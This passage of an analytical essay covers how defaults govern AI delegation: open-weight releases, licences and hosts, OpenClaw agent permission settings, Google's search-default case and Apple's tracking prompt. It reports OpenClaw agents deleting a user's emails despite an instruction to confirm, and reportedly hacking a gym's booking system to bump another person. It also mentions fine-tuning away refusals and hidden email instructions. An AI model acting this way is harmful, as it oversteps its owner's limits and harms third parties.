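Further training can remove a model's refusals, and the developer can't recall a downloaded copy, as Constantin notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

Less visible tendencies may last longer. A refusal interrupts people's work, so they have a reason to remove it, but they rarely notice which of two reasonable options a model tends to favour. None of the analysts in Anthropic's trial suspected that anyone had told their agent to take a side. An insurer running an open model has no more reason than those analysts to look for such a preference, and can't remove one it hasn't noticed.

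Leaving material out of training is a different kind of default, because the model then lacks an ability instead of declining to use it. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the text K3.1 Pro learned from and from the exercises it practised on. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limit of hacking ability. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data.

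How large the cuts look depends on the comparison. The released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the uncut model's 9.5%. But its predecessor, K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed roughly a sixth of the uncut model's gain of about 57 points. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than the released K3.1 Pro. The cuts therefore kept K3.1 Pro below what people could already download, as Moonshot intended, but did little to limit anyone willing to use DeepSeek's model instead.

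The effect was probably small partly because general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, is useful for hacking. The timing of the cuts probably mattered too. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares K3's base and differs mainly in later training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a model that never saw the material, which might score much lower.

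Restoring a missing skill should be harder than removing a refusal, since somebody has to find suitable data and pay for the training. It is unclear how much harder it is for K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public only since 4 November. Moonshot also ran the test itself and benefits from the result, since the 81% score makes its model look capable and the missing 9.5 points make the company look responsible.

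Leaving out training data suits narrow, specialised skills but can't do much for most of the defaults that affect delegation. A developer couldn't use it to stop an open model from settling insurance claims without a human, because settling a claim takes reading, arithmetic and some common sense, and a model without those would be useless for everything else. A model learns to ask before making a payment through training, so further training can undo the habit.

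### Licences that restrict money more than use

After release, the licence attached to the weights is the contract that remains. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds open models, divides licences into permissive and custom ones. Permissive licences let people use, change, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the notice. DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 all have permissive licences. An insurer that replaced Claude with one of these models would no longer have a contractual duty to have a human review refusals, though insurance law would still apply.

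Custom licences add conditions, many of which concern money or publicity. Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, required very large products to display the model's name. Kimi K3's licence goes further. A business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Zhipu's GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold.

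Some custom licences do restrict use. Meta's Llama and Muse models and MiniMax's M3 come with acceptable-use policies. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma also let Google restrict use remotely, but it dropped those terms with Gemma 4. Gemma's and Kimi's licences suggest that developers are loosening limits on how people use models while tightening limits on who profits from them, though two model families are weak evidence of a trend.

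Enforcement is doubtful for both kinds of condition. Lambert reports that much of this licensing is untested in court, and that requirements to display a model's name have mostly been ineffective. A developer can see even less of how a downloaded model is used than of how a hosted one is used, because an insurer that breaks the licence on its own servers leaves no trace the developer could find.

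The developer also has little incentive to enforce use restrictions. The developer of a free model loses nothing when an insurer skips a human review, and a lawsuit would cost it money. Moonshot has more reason to sue a cloud company that resells K3 without an agreement, because it loses income. Courts may well enforce the revenue clauses long before anyone brings a case about a use restriction.

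Customers may not know which licence applies. Yuskeselieva writes in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* that licence labels on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are often unreliable, and that companies offering models through the cloud follow no common practice for disclosing the underlying model. The insurer might buy claims software under the seller's brand name and never learn that it runs on a modified Llama subject to Meta's conditions.

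### Hosts as a substitute for the developer

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run, so most customers will pay another company to host the model. A host can see the traffic, write its own usage policy and close accounts, so it can replace more of the developer's lost controls than a licence can.

Competition from other hosts weakens any one host's policy. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to different hosts, already offered the model from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's price. An insurer that dislikes one host's policy can move to another and keep exactly the same model at the same price, whereas one that dislikes Anthropic's policy has to switch to a different model, test it and perhaps rewrite its instructions. A strict host therefore mostly loses customers, and the most permissive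 reputable host decides what is available.

Moonshot could prevent this by insisting that cloud platforms hosting its models require human review of refused claims. These hosts generally need Moonshot's agreement anyway, because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed the $20 million threshold, according to Interconnected, which calls it "comically low". Databricks, a large data and AI company, already passes some conditions on to customers who use Kimi models. Its terms forbid them to build competing models with Kimi or remove its notices. These conditions protect Moonshot's business but don't help a driver whose claim is refused.

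### Agent software that doesn't ask

Anyone who obtains a model still needs software that lets it act, and that software has its own defaults. OpenClaw is an open-source program that turns a model into a personal assistant, which its owner can message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In early April 2026, OpenClaw changed its default so that the agent runs commands on its owner's computer without asking, a setting the release notes call "YOLO mode".

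OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the manual page on these settings, still gives the same default, which lets any command run without a prompt. Sandboxing, which would confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, is also off by default. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that the program starts out as an assistant for "one trusted operator" and that companies wanting something stricter must configure it.

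The defaults are much stricter about who can give the agent instructions. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer a stranger with a pairing code instead of acting on the message, and a normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine. These are sensible protections against an outsider trying to take over the agent, but they help much less when the agent misunderstands its owner or reads an email that contains hidden instructions.

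Owners can choose stricter settings. A preset called "cautious" runs commands from an approved list, asks about any others, and blocks them if nobody answers. In an automatic mode, much like auto mode in Claude Code, a reviewer allows a command, refuses it or passes it to a person. Owners can select the cautious preset by typing one line, but they have to stop a running assistant first, which is more trouble than pressing Shift+Tab in Claude Code. The research on defaults suggests that many owners won't switch.

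Anyone who distributes OpenClaw can also change its defaults. Kilo's *Exec Approvals*, the manual for a version called KiloClaw, describes the opposite default, under which the agent may not run any commands on the host machine until the owner lists the permitted ones. Two people with the same model and nearly the same program can therefore start with opposite defaults, depending on where they got the software.

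The best-known OpenClaw incident happened in February, before the change of default. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted more than 200 emails. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". According to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026), she couldn't stop it remotely and had to get to her computer. The agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its long conversation to save space. Claude Code can lose instructions in the same way.

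A permission prompt enforced by the software would not have depended on the agent's memory. But OpenClaw's approval setting covers commands run on the computer, so a stricter setting would have saved the emails only if the agent deleted them with such a command. OpenClaw's maintainers removed the prompts less than six weeks later.

In August, an OpenClaw agent booking a gym class reportedly hacked the gym's booking system and removed another person from the waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). That person had no say in which software the agent's owner used or whether the agent asked before acting.

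These incidents are evidence about agent software more than about open weights, because OpenClaw also runs closed models. When it runs Claude through Claude Code, OpenClaw's own approval settings, including YOLO mode, take precedence. Anthropic loses control of the autonomy setting even though it hasn't released any weights. It still controls the model's training and usage policy, and it can still see the traffic, which an open-weight developer could not.

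### How much work has moved

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers it surveyed used open models, 50% alongside closed models and 29% exclusively. The other 21% used only closed models. It also reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

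Both figures probably overstate how much delegated work runs on open models. A company with an Anthropic or OpenAI account can send requests directly rather than through OpenRouter, so much closed-model use is missing from OpenRouter's data. The survey counts a developer who tried Qwen in their spare time the same as one whose employer uses it to settle a million claims, and Mozilla found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla has also campaigned for open software since its founding and would like the open share to be large.

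Which work shifts to open models may matter more than how much. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive tasks, such as automating a company's back office. Software sends these tasks to a model with nobody watching. If the prediction is right, developers of closed models will lose influence fastest over the work that people have delegated most completely.

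Open models also have to be good enough, and several groups have estimated how far they trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the release of each open model's weights and the earlier public release of the first closed model with the same score on one index. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been out for 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights were released. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averaged the gap on its own index over 2026, and Mozilla used data on the length of software tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

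| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model, on 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open model, same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average for the best open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

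The longer lag on private benchmarks may arise because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so that lag is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. By these estimates, a developer that restricts a new ability has three to ten months before a roughly equal open model appears without the developer's rules.

The average lag can hide much larger gaps in particular skills. In the government evaluation, K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. A default that limits the most advanced hacking may therefore hold for longer than the overall lag suggests. The lag hardly matters for routine jobs, since last spring's models could already read a repair estimate and the insurer can switch models at any time.

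### The reach of a default

A small calculation can show how open models reduce the influence of a closed developer's default. Let *c* be the share of delegated work done in products whose settings the developer controls, and *s* the stickiness, the share that stays on whatever setting it is given. The reach of the default is then

reach = *c* × *s*

If closed products handle 80% of delegated work and stickiness is 0.6, the default's reach, meaning the share of all delegated work it governs, is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the closed share drops to 50%, reach falls to 0.30, and the developer would need a stickiness of 0.96 to make up the loss. These inputs are invented because nobody publishes the share of delegated work that runs on closed products. With a stickiness of 0.27, the average in studies of yes-or-no choices, the same drop in closed share would reduce reach from 0.22 to 0.14.

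The calculation assumes that the work that moves to open-weight models is typical of the work done on closed products, but it may not be. People who leave because they want more control than a closed product allows are likely to have changed its settings already, so their departure doesn't reduce the amount of work done under the defaults. A firm that leaves to save money may never have changed the settings, in which case its departure does reduce that amount. The next table shows how much this difference matters when the closed share falls from 80% to 50%.

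| Which work leaves closed products | Reach afterwards | Stickiness of the work that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Only work whose users had changed the default | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| A typical mix | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Only work that was on the default | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Early on, the people who leave are probably closer to the top row, since running an open model takes effort and technical interest. Price could change that, because in Mozilla's comparison the best open model costs 60% as much as the closed leader and scores three points lower. That may appeal to many firms that have no opinion about permission prompts.

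Work that moves elsewhere also comes under a new default. In the typical mix, 30% of all delegated work moves. If users keep the new software's default for 60% of that work, another 18% of the total runs under a default they didn't choose. Together with the 30% still under the developer's defaults, this makes 48%, the same share as before. On these assumptions, defaults govern as much work as they did before, but OpenClaw's maintainers or a cloud host set more of them.

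### The case for release

Open-weight release gives users a kind of control that a closed product's settings cannot. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes people who built or used models without asking permission. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

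An organization that controls its own settings can also keep anyone else from changing them. Anthropic gave many Claude Code users one week's notice before auto mode became their default. A hospital with its own copy of a model and its own agent software could require an approval prompt before every action for as long as it liked, and no supplier could loosen that rule. Open-weight release can therefore lead to stricter settings as well as looser ones. Release also addresses part of the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, since a downloaded model doesn't change unless its owner changes it.

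Lambert lists concern about concentrated power among the main reasons people support open models, because it is hard to see how one group could earn enough trust to govern such a technology alone. This argument should matter to anyone worried that a few companies decide how much the world delegates to AI. Moonshot adds that open weights let more organisations check their own software for flaws, although attackers can use the same model to search for them.

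Open-weight release gives the freedom to change a developer's defaults to whoever runs the model. An insurer that leaves Anthropic for an open model escapes Anthropic's rule about human review, and its customers lose whatever protection that rule gave them without gaining any say. Many of those who run open models won't use the freedom, because they will keep the defaults of the agent software they install. Release also doesn't spread the power to train models very widely. The most popular open models come mostly from a few Chinese companies, whose choices about refusals and preferences come with every download.

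The strength of this reply depends on who bears the risk. A farmer who photographs her own cassava leaf chooses for herself and lives with the result, so a developer's permission rules would mostly get in her way. But once the insurer runs its own model, the driver with the dented door is left with insurance law as her main protection.

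## Google's search default and browser choice screens

Search engines are a useful comparison for AI settings because researchers have directly measured what happens when the default changes. Nearly every phone and browser comes with a default search engine, usually Google, and anyone can switch to another in about a minute.

### How Google became the default

Most people search by typing a query into the browser's address bar or a search box on the phone's home screen, and the device sends it to the default engine. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) found that Google had used contracts for these defaults to maintain an illegal monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarises the findings, though it was written to defend them on appeal.

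In 2005, Google began giving Apple a share of its advertising revenue in return for being the only default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be allowed to pick other engines and still get paid, but Google refused. For Android phones, Google licensed its app store and other apps free of charge to manufacturers that put its search box on the home screen and preinstalled its Chrome browser. Under further contracts, Google paid Samsung, Motorola and the three big American phone carriers a share of search revenue on condition that they didn't preinstall a rival search service.

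Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 under contracts that made it the default search engine, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. About half of US search queries went through defaults set by these contracts, and another 20% went through Chrome on devices where people had downloaded it themselves.

The court found that users rarely changed the default and that many didn't know there was one. It also found that the contracts kept rivals from improving. Companies use what people type and click to improve their search engines, and Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of such data. Microsoft's Bing, the second-largest engine, would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much.

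Google argues that it won the defaults on merit. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes its claim that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" the engine that served their users best and earned them the most. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*, filed in support of Google, adds that although half of all queries pass through a default, it doesn't follow that half would go to other engines without one. The government's expert accepted that over 90% of Americans would pick Google from a choice screen, which requires users to select an engine.

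That objection is correct about the 50% figure. But if people would choose Google anyway, it is unclear why Google pays $26 billion a year to be the default.

### The remedy and the appeals

Judge Amit Mehta set the remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and supply them with search results. Some of the remedies cover generative AI products, which he saw as a potential threat to Google's dominance. He didn't make Google sell Chrome (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). The remedies last six years (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*).

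Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but 9to5Mac reports that it can't make the payments depend on keeping that position for more than a year, so rivals get an annual chance to outbid it. Judge Mehta also declined to order choice screens. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes his conclusion that they were "not likely to change the competitive landscape", which the government's economists had conceded.

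Both sides appealed. Google wants the whole ruling reversed, while the government and the states want a ban on payments for defaults. Mehta had rejected a ban because it could harm Google's partners, such as browser makers that depend on the money. The states reply that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists support a stronger remedy in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*.

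The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its brief on 21 October 2026. The two sides had jointly asked for one as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Paying people to try Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) directly tested why people stay with Google. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. A browser extension recorded which search engine each person used, from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The final analysis covered 1,461 people, about 96% of whom mainly used Google at the start.

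The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups. A control group learned how to edit bookmarks, a task unrelated to search. An "active choice" group had to choose a default search engine and then got step-by-step help setting it. A "switch bonus" group was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then also had to make an active choice. A "default change" group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back.

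| Group | Bing's share while the offer or choice applied | Bing's share near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1% | 1% |
| Active choice | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus, all payments | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | 73% | 40% |

In the active choice group, where people had to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of Google users decided to switch, even with the setting in front of them and instructions for changing it.

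Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, so many must have been close to indifferent between Bing and Google. Offering $10 raised it to 64%, but $25 raised it only to 74%, which suggests that a sizeable minority strongly preferred Google.

Many people kept using Bing after the payments ended. Of those who switched for the bonus, a third kept Bing when they made their active choice two weeks later. They differed from the active choice group mainly in having used Bing. In the default change group, 81% accepted the offer. Among those who switched, Bing's share was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months, though they were paid for only two days.

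### Inattention, habit and real preference

Someone might stay on Bing for two months because they forgot to switch back, grew used to it, or found it better than expected. Comparing the groups separates some of these reasons.

Experience with Bing explains most of the difference between the switch bonus group (22%) and the active choice group (2.5%). Both groups had to make an unpaid choice, but only the switch bonus group had tried Bing. That group's ratings of Bing's overall quality relative to Google's also rose, closing about a third of the initial gap.

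Inattention helps explain why even more of the default change group, 40%, ended up on Bing. Nobody asked its members to choose again, so some who preferred Google stayed on Bing anyway. The 18-point difference from the switch bonus group is only a rough measure of this effect because more people accepted the two-day offer. Among people who switched, 46% of the default change group stayed on Bing, compared with about 35% of the bonus group. This 11-point difference may understate the effect, because the two-day offer probably attracted more people who preferred Google than the two-week offer did, and without inattention fewer of them would have stayed.

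The exit survey supports both explanations. Of the people in the default change group who still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all the results and estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine unless something makes them. They estimated the cost of switching itself at less than a cent per fortnight. That figure comes from a desktop study in which very few Google users wanted to switch, so it is weak evidence of how hard people find the settings on a phone.

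Habit is harder to separate from learning. Of the bonus group members who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (people could give both answers). The researchers found that predicted market shares were similar under either interpretation. The distinction matters more for judging whether switching made anyone better off, since someone who has merely got used to Bing may have lost the same familiarity with Google.

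The researchers also secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the paid users, so that the worst links on each page came first. These users noticed, and their opinion of Bing improved much less than that of users who saw normal results. The reversal lowered ratings of Bing's links by slightly more than using normal Bing had raised them, so Google users had apparently expected Bing to be nearly as bad as the reversed version. Yet the reversal cut Bing's later share by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance, though the true loss could be as large as 9.

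A real preference for Google still explains most of its share. In the model, Google would keep about 76% of American desktop searches, down from 89%, if everyone paid attention, faced no switching costs and knew how good both engines were.

| Policy | Google's share | Change in users' welfare, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
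| Active choice in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Bing as the default in both browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

The fourth row helps explain Google's payments. Being the default gains Google very little compared with a neutral choice screen, but 39 percentage points compared with Bing being the default. Much of what Google pays Apple for is therefore the certainty that no competitor will be the default, so Safari users don't spend two weeks with another search engine and find it acceptable.

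Some of these predictions are uncertain. Active choice everywhere slightly helps Google because people whose browser defaults to Bing tend to switch to Google when asked. Nearly all of the $5.47 gain comes from users of Edge, where Bing is the default, but the experiment tested this switching on only 32 Bing users. The $73 loss depends on how strongly the most loyal users prefer Google, which the researchers capped at the largest payment they had tested. With a higher cap, the loss grew to about $110.

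The participants also take surveys for money, so a $10 offer may have tempted them more than it would most people. Three members of the team previously worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft provided data from Bing.

Those data also cast doubt on one of the court's remedies. The model predicts that if Bing had all of Google's data, the share of searches in which people click its top result would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Google's market share would hardly change. The researchers call this part of the work speculative. Even so, it suggests that the payments Mehta left in place may matter much more than the data remedy he relied on.

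### Choice screens in Europe

European regulators have used choice screens since 2010, when Microsoft began showing Windows users a list of browsers as part of a competition settlement. Internet Explorer's share of European web use fell from about 45% to 38% that year, according to the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Chrome gained most of that share, but it was also growing quickly in North America, where there was no such screen. The before-and-after figures are therefore not enough to determine how much of the fall the screen caused.

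A software update later removed the browser choice screen from millions of computers, and the European Commission took more than a year to act. It fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. If the screen had been getting many people to switch browsers, someone would probably have noticed its absence sooner.

Google added a search choice screen to new Android phones in Europe after losing a competition case in 2018. At first, rival engines had to bid in an auction for a place, which favoured engines that earned the most per user over those people might have preferred. Google dropped the auction in 2021 and lengthened the list, but its share of European mobile searches stayed at around 97%. A study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo also found only a small effect. A similar remedy in Russia did much more for the local engine Yandex, which many Russians already knew and used.

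Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show choice screens for browsers, and Google to show them for search engines too. Several small browsers reported a jump in new iPhone users, but they started from very low numbers. Google's share of European searches was around 90% before and after the change.

Kandula (2026), in *Competition by Design*, notes that there is still little evidence on whether choice screens can change markets or help consumers. Market shares are a crude measure of their effect, because a screen shown only on new phones takes years to reach everyone, and other things change in the meantime.

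The Bing experiment suggests that timing matters more than layout. Participants had clear wording and personal guidance, which is more help than any screen on a new phone provides, and they still chose Google. During phone setup, people have to compare an engine they know with several they have never tried. In the model, asking people to choose an engine reduces Google's share by about 15 points if they have used Bing for two weeks first, and by about 1 point if they haven't.

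### What carries over to autonomy settings

The default change group resembles the Claude Code users whose sessions began opening in auto mode in August. In both cases, someone else's decision put people on a new setting, and nothing later required them to reconsider it. But the search users knew about the change, because they had accepted $10 and made it themselves. People who never agreed to a change could easily be less attentive to it.

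The experiment also suggests a problem with asking new users to pick an autonomy setting. Someone who has never used an agent can't know how tiresome the prompts are or how often the agent makes mistakes. Their answer would probably reflect the product's reputation or the order of the buttons. A developer could instead let people work in each mode for a week before asking them to choose, much as the delayed choice screen did.

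A two-week trial is a better guide to a search engine than to an autonomy setting. Users see Bing's quality in every search, so two weeks are enough to form a fair opinion. The benefit of auto mode is just as visible, but its main drawback is a rare accident. Suppose, for illustration, that auto mode causes one serious loss in every 200 sessions, and that a new user runs 20 sessions during the trial. About 90% of users (0.995²⁰) would finish the trial without a loss, and would then make their choice having seen only the advantages. A developer would have to supply the missing information, for example by showing how often each mode had led to serious harm among all users.

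Search engines are also close substitutes. The typical Chrome user in the model would accept about $3 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks. An autonomy setting, by contrast, changes what a product does. Moving from Manual to auto mode gives the agent decisions that the user used to make, and a mistake can do far more harm than a poor list of links. The harm can also fall on someone else, such as the insurance customer whose claim the agent settles.

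Google and Anthropic also have different commercial incentives. Google pays Apple to keep a competitor out, so a regulator can ban the payment or let rivals bid. Anthropic sets the default mode in its own product and keeps the customer whichever mode they use. Competition law offers no obvious remedy for that kind of default, and market share would not show whether it was right. A regulator would have to decide how much autonomy is appropriate for a given kind of work, which courts have never had to do in search engine cases.

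## Apple's tracking prompt and the advertising industry

Apple could change a default on every iPhone by updating its own software, whereas Google had to pay other companies to make it their default. In April 2021, with iOS 14.5, Apple began requiring apps to get users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, a rule it calls App Tracking Transparency. The rule disrupted a large part of the advertising industry within months, but the first fine over it came almost four years after it took effect.

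### A question in every app

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps. Before the update, apps could read it unless the user had found the setting that switched it off. If someone tapped a Facebook advert for running shoes and bought a pair in the shoe company's app, that app could send the identifier and a record of the sale to Meta, which owns Facebook. Meta then knew that the advert had worked and what sort of person to show it to next. Now an app without the user's permission gets a row of zeros instead of the identifier.

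To get permission, an app has to show a prompt that Apple mostly wrote. The original version asked whether to allow the app "to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites", and the app's maker could add only a sentence or two. Users could answer "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow". They can also switch off all such requests, and Apple then treats every app that asks as if the user had refused it.

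The default is therefore no tracking, but users also have to make a choice when an app's developer wants to track them. In requiring a choice, the rule works like a choice screen, and the wording of the prompt matters.

Apple treated its own advertising more leniently. It sells adverts in the App Store and its News app, and says the data it may use to choose them include people's downloads, purchases, reading and App Store searches. Apple doesn't define this as tracking, because the data come from its own services. At first Apple didn't ask permission for these adverts, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it for that. Since iOS 15 it has used a separate prompt about personalised adverts. The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai's *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), noticed that the button for refusing is at the top of the tracking prompt but at the bottom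 of the prompt for Apple's own adverts.

### How many people agree

Most people refused tracking at first. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) cites press reports and analytics firms that put refusals at roughly 80% to 85% of people who saw the prompt. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives an opt-in rate of 11% to 15% after the launch. It also cites Adjust, a company that measures advertising for app makers, which put the rate at 38% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier.

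The rise from 35% to 38% may well be real, since both figures come from the same company. Much of the larger gap between 2021 and 2026 could come from differences in who is counted. Suppose 1,000 people install a game, and 200 of them have switched off all tracking requests. The game doesn't ask until the third session, and by then 350 of the other 800 have deleted it. The remaining 450 see the prompt, and 170 agree. The opt-in rate is 17% of everyone who installed the game but 38% of those who saw the prompt. App makers have also had five years to learn when to ask. Those whose users nearly always refuse may have stopped asking, which would raise the average even if no users had changed their minds.

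Even by the highest of these figures, most people refuse tracking. Asking people to choose had a large effect in advertising but little in search, where most already had the engine they preferred. The old tracking default therefore can't have matched what most people would have chosen, at least when asked in Apple's words.

### What it cost advertisers

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company around $10 billion that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. This was a forecast, but *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy Centric Policies* (Kesler, 2022) lists it as a loss that had happened. The paper also reports that app developers told the British competition authority their revenue had fallen by at least 15% to 20%. Meta had reasons to choose a high number, because it had campaigned against the prompt and had to explain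 slowing growth to its shareholders. The developers also had an interest in reporting large losses.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much tracking data are worth. It reports a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. In some campaigns, Meta used data about purchases elsewhere to decide who saw an advert. In others, it looked for people likely to click, which requires no outside data. Without the outside data, the median cost of winning one extra customer would rise 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, and small advertisers would suffer most.

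Wernerfelt and colleagues released the first version of their paper in 2022, when two of the four authors worked at Meta. Their experiment measured the effect of losing all outside data, whereas Apple's prompt removed only some of it and Meta then adjusted its methods. Aridor and colleagues therefore think the experiment probably overstates the prompt's effect.

Aridor and colleagues looked instead at what happened after the launch. They measured clicks, which Meta can always see, rather than the sales Meta attributed to its adverts. Once users refused tracking, Meta could no longer see many of those sales and replaced them with statistical estimates. Within the same advertisers' accounts, the researchers compared campaigns aimed at sales on other sites, which depend on tracking, with campaigns aimed at clicks, which don't. The click rate of the sales campaigns fell by 37% relative to that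 of the click campaigns, equivalent to a drop from 14 clicks per 1,000 views to about 9.

Aridor and colleagues also examined whether shops lost revenue as a result. They split 1,801 online retailers into halves by the share of revenue that had come through Facebook and Instagram, and followed both for 18 months after the launch. In their June 2024 draft, they reported that revenue at the more dependent firms fell by 39% relative to the others. In the version for *Management Science* (2025), they used several methods and estimated a relative fall of 8% to 40%.

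The top of that range, a 39% loss, is hard to believe because the median retailer in the draft earned only about a quarter of its revenue from people on Apple's mobile devices. About 1% came from visits directly from Facebook or Instagram, though this understates Meta's importance because people often see an advert and buy later by another route. Small shops that advertised on Instagram may also have grown unusually fast during the pandemic and then shrunk for reasons unrelated to Apple, but the two groups showed no clear difference in trend before the launch.

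The pattern of losses is more convincing than their size. Small firms accounted for the decline, while larger ones showed no clear loss. In a separate set of 222 shops, orders from new customers fell by 28.5% at the firms that depended most on Meta, but repeat orders did not clearly change. One would expect this if the prompt had mainly made it harder to find potential new customers. Advertisers who relied heavily on Meta moved about five percentage points of their spending to Google and almost none to TikTok.

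Apple may have had a financial motive beyond its own adverts. It often takes a commission when people pay for apps but generally gets no share of apps' advertising income, so it would gain if weaker advertising led more apps to charge. PPC Land reports that a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler found almost no shift towards charging. The likelihood that an iPhone app charged an upfront price rose by 0.071 percentage points compared with apps on Google's store, or about seven apps in every 10,000.

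### Less tracking, and ways around the rule

The studies of advertising leave out what people gained from being tracked less. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) looked at this in *Goodbye Tracking?* by comparing versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apple's block stopped apps without permission from collecting the identifier. But the average app still contained about as many tracking libraries (other companies' code that gathers data on users) as before.

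Many apps also still collected device details that can be combined to identify a single phone, a method known as fingerprinting. Apple's developer guidance, *User Privacy and Data Use*, bans fingerprinting. It also bans using a scrambled email address as a substitute identifier without permission. Kollnig and colleagues nevertheless found some apps using a shared identifier built from device details.

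Tracking became harder and less reliable, but it didn't stop. As with AI agents, the limit that software enforces held up better than the written rule, which in this case bans fingerprinting. Apple has trouble detecting fingerprinting because a company can combine the details about a device on its own servers.

Large companies also depended less on data shared between companies. Meta and Google collect a lot of data about people on their own services, and Apple's rule doesn't restrict that collection. A small publisher has no comparable data, so the rule hurts it more.

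### What the competition authorities objected to

French advertising and media associations complained about the prompt in October 2020, six months before it appeared. In March 2021 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, refused to suspend Apple's plan but kept investigating. It fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. The authority's *Targeted advertising* explains that it did not object to the prompt's aim. It accepted that the prompt probably benefited users' privacy and that Apple could go further than the law required.

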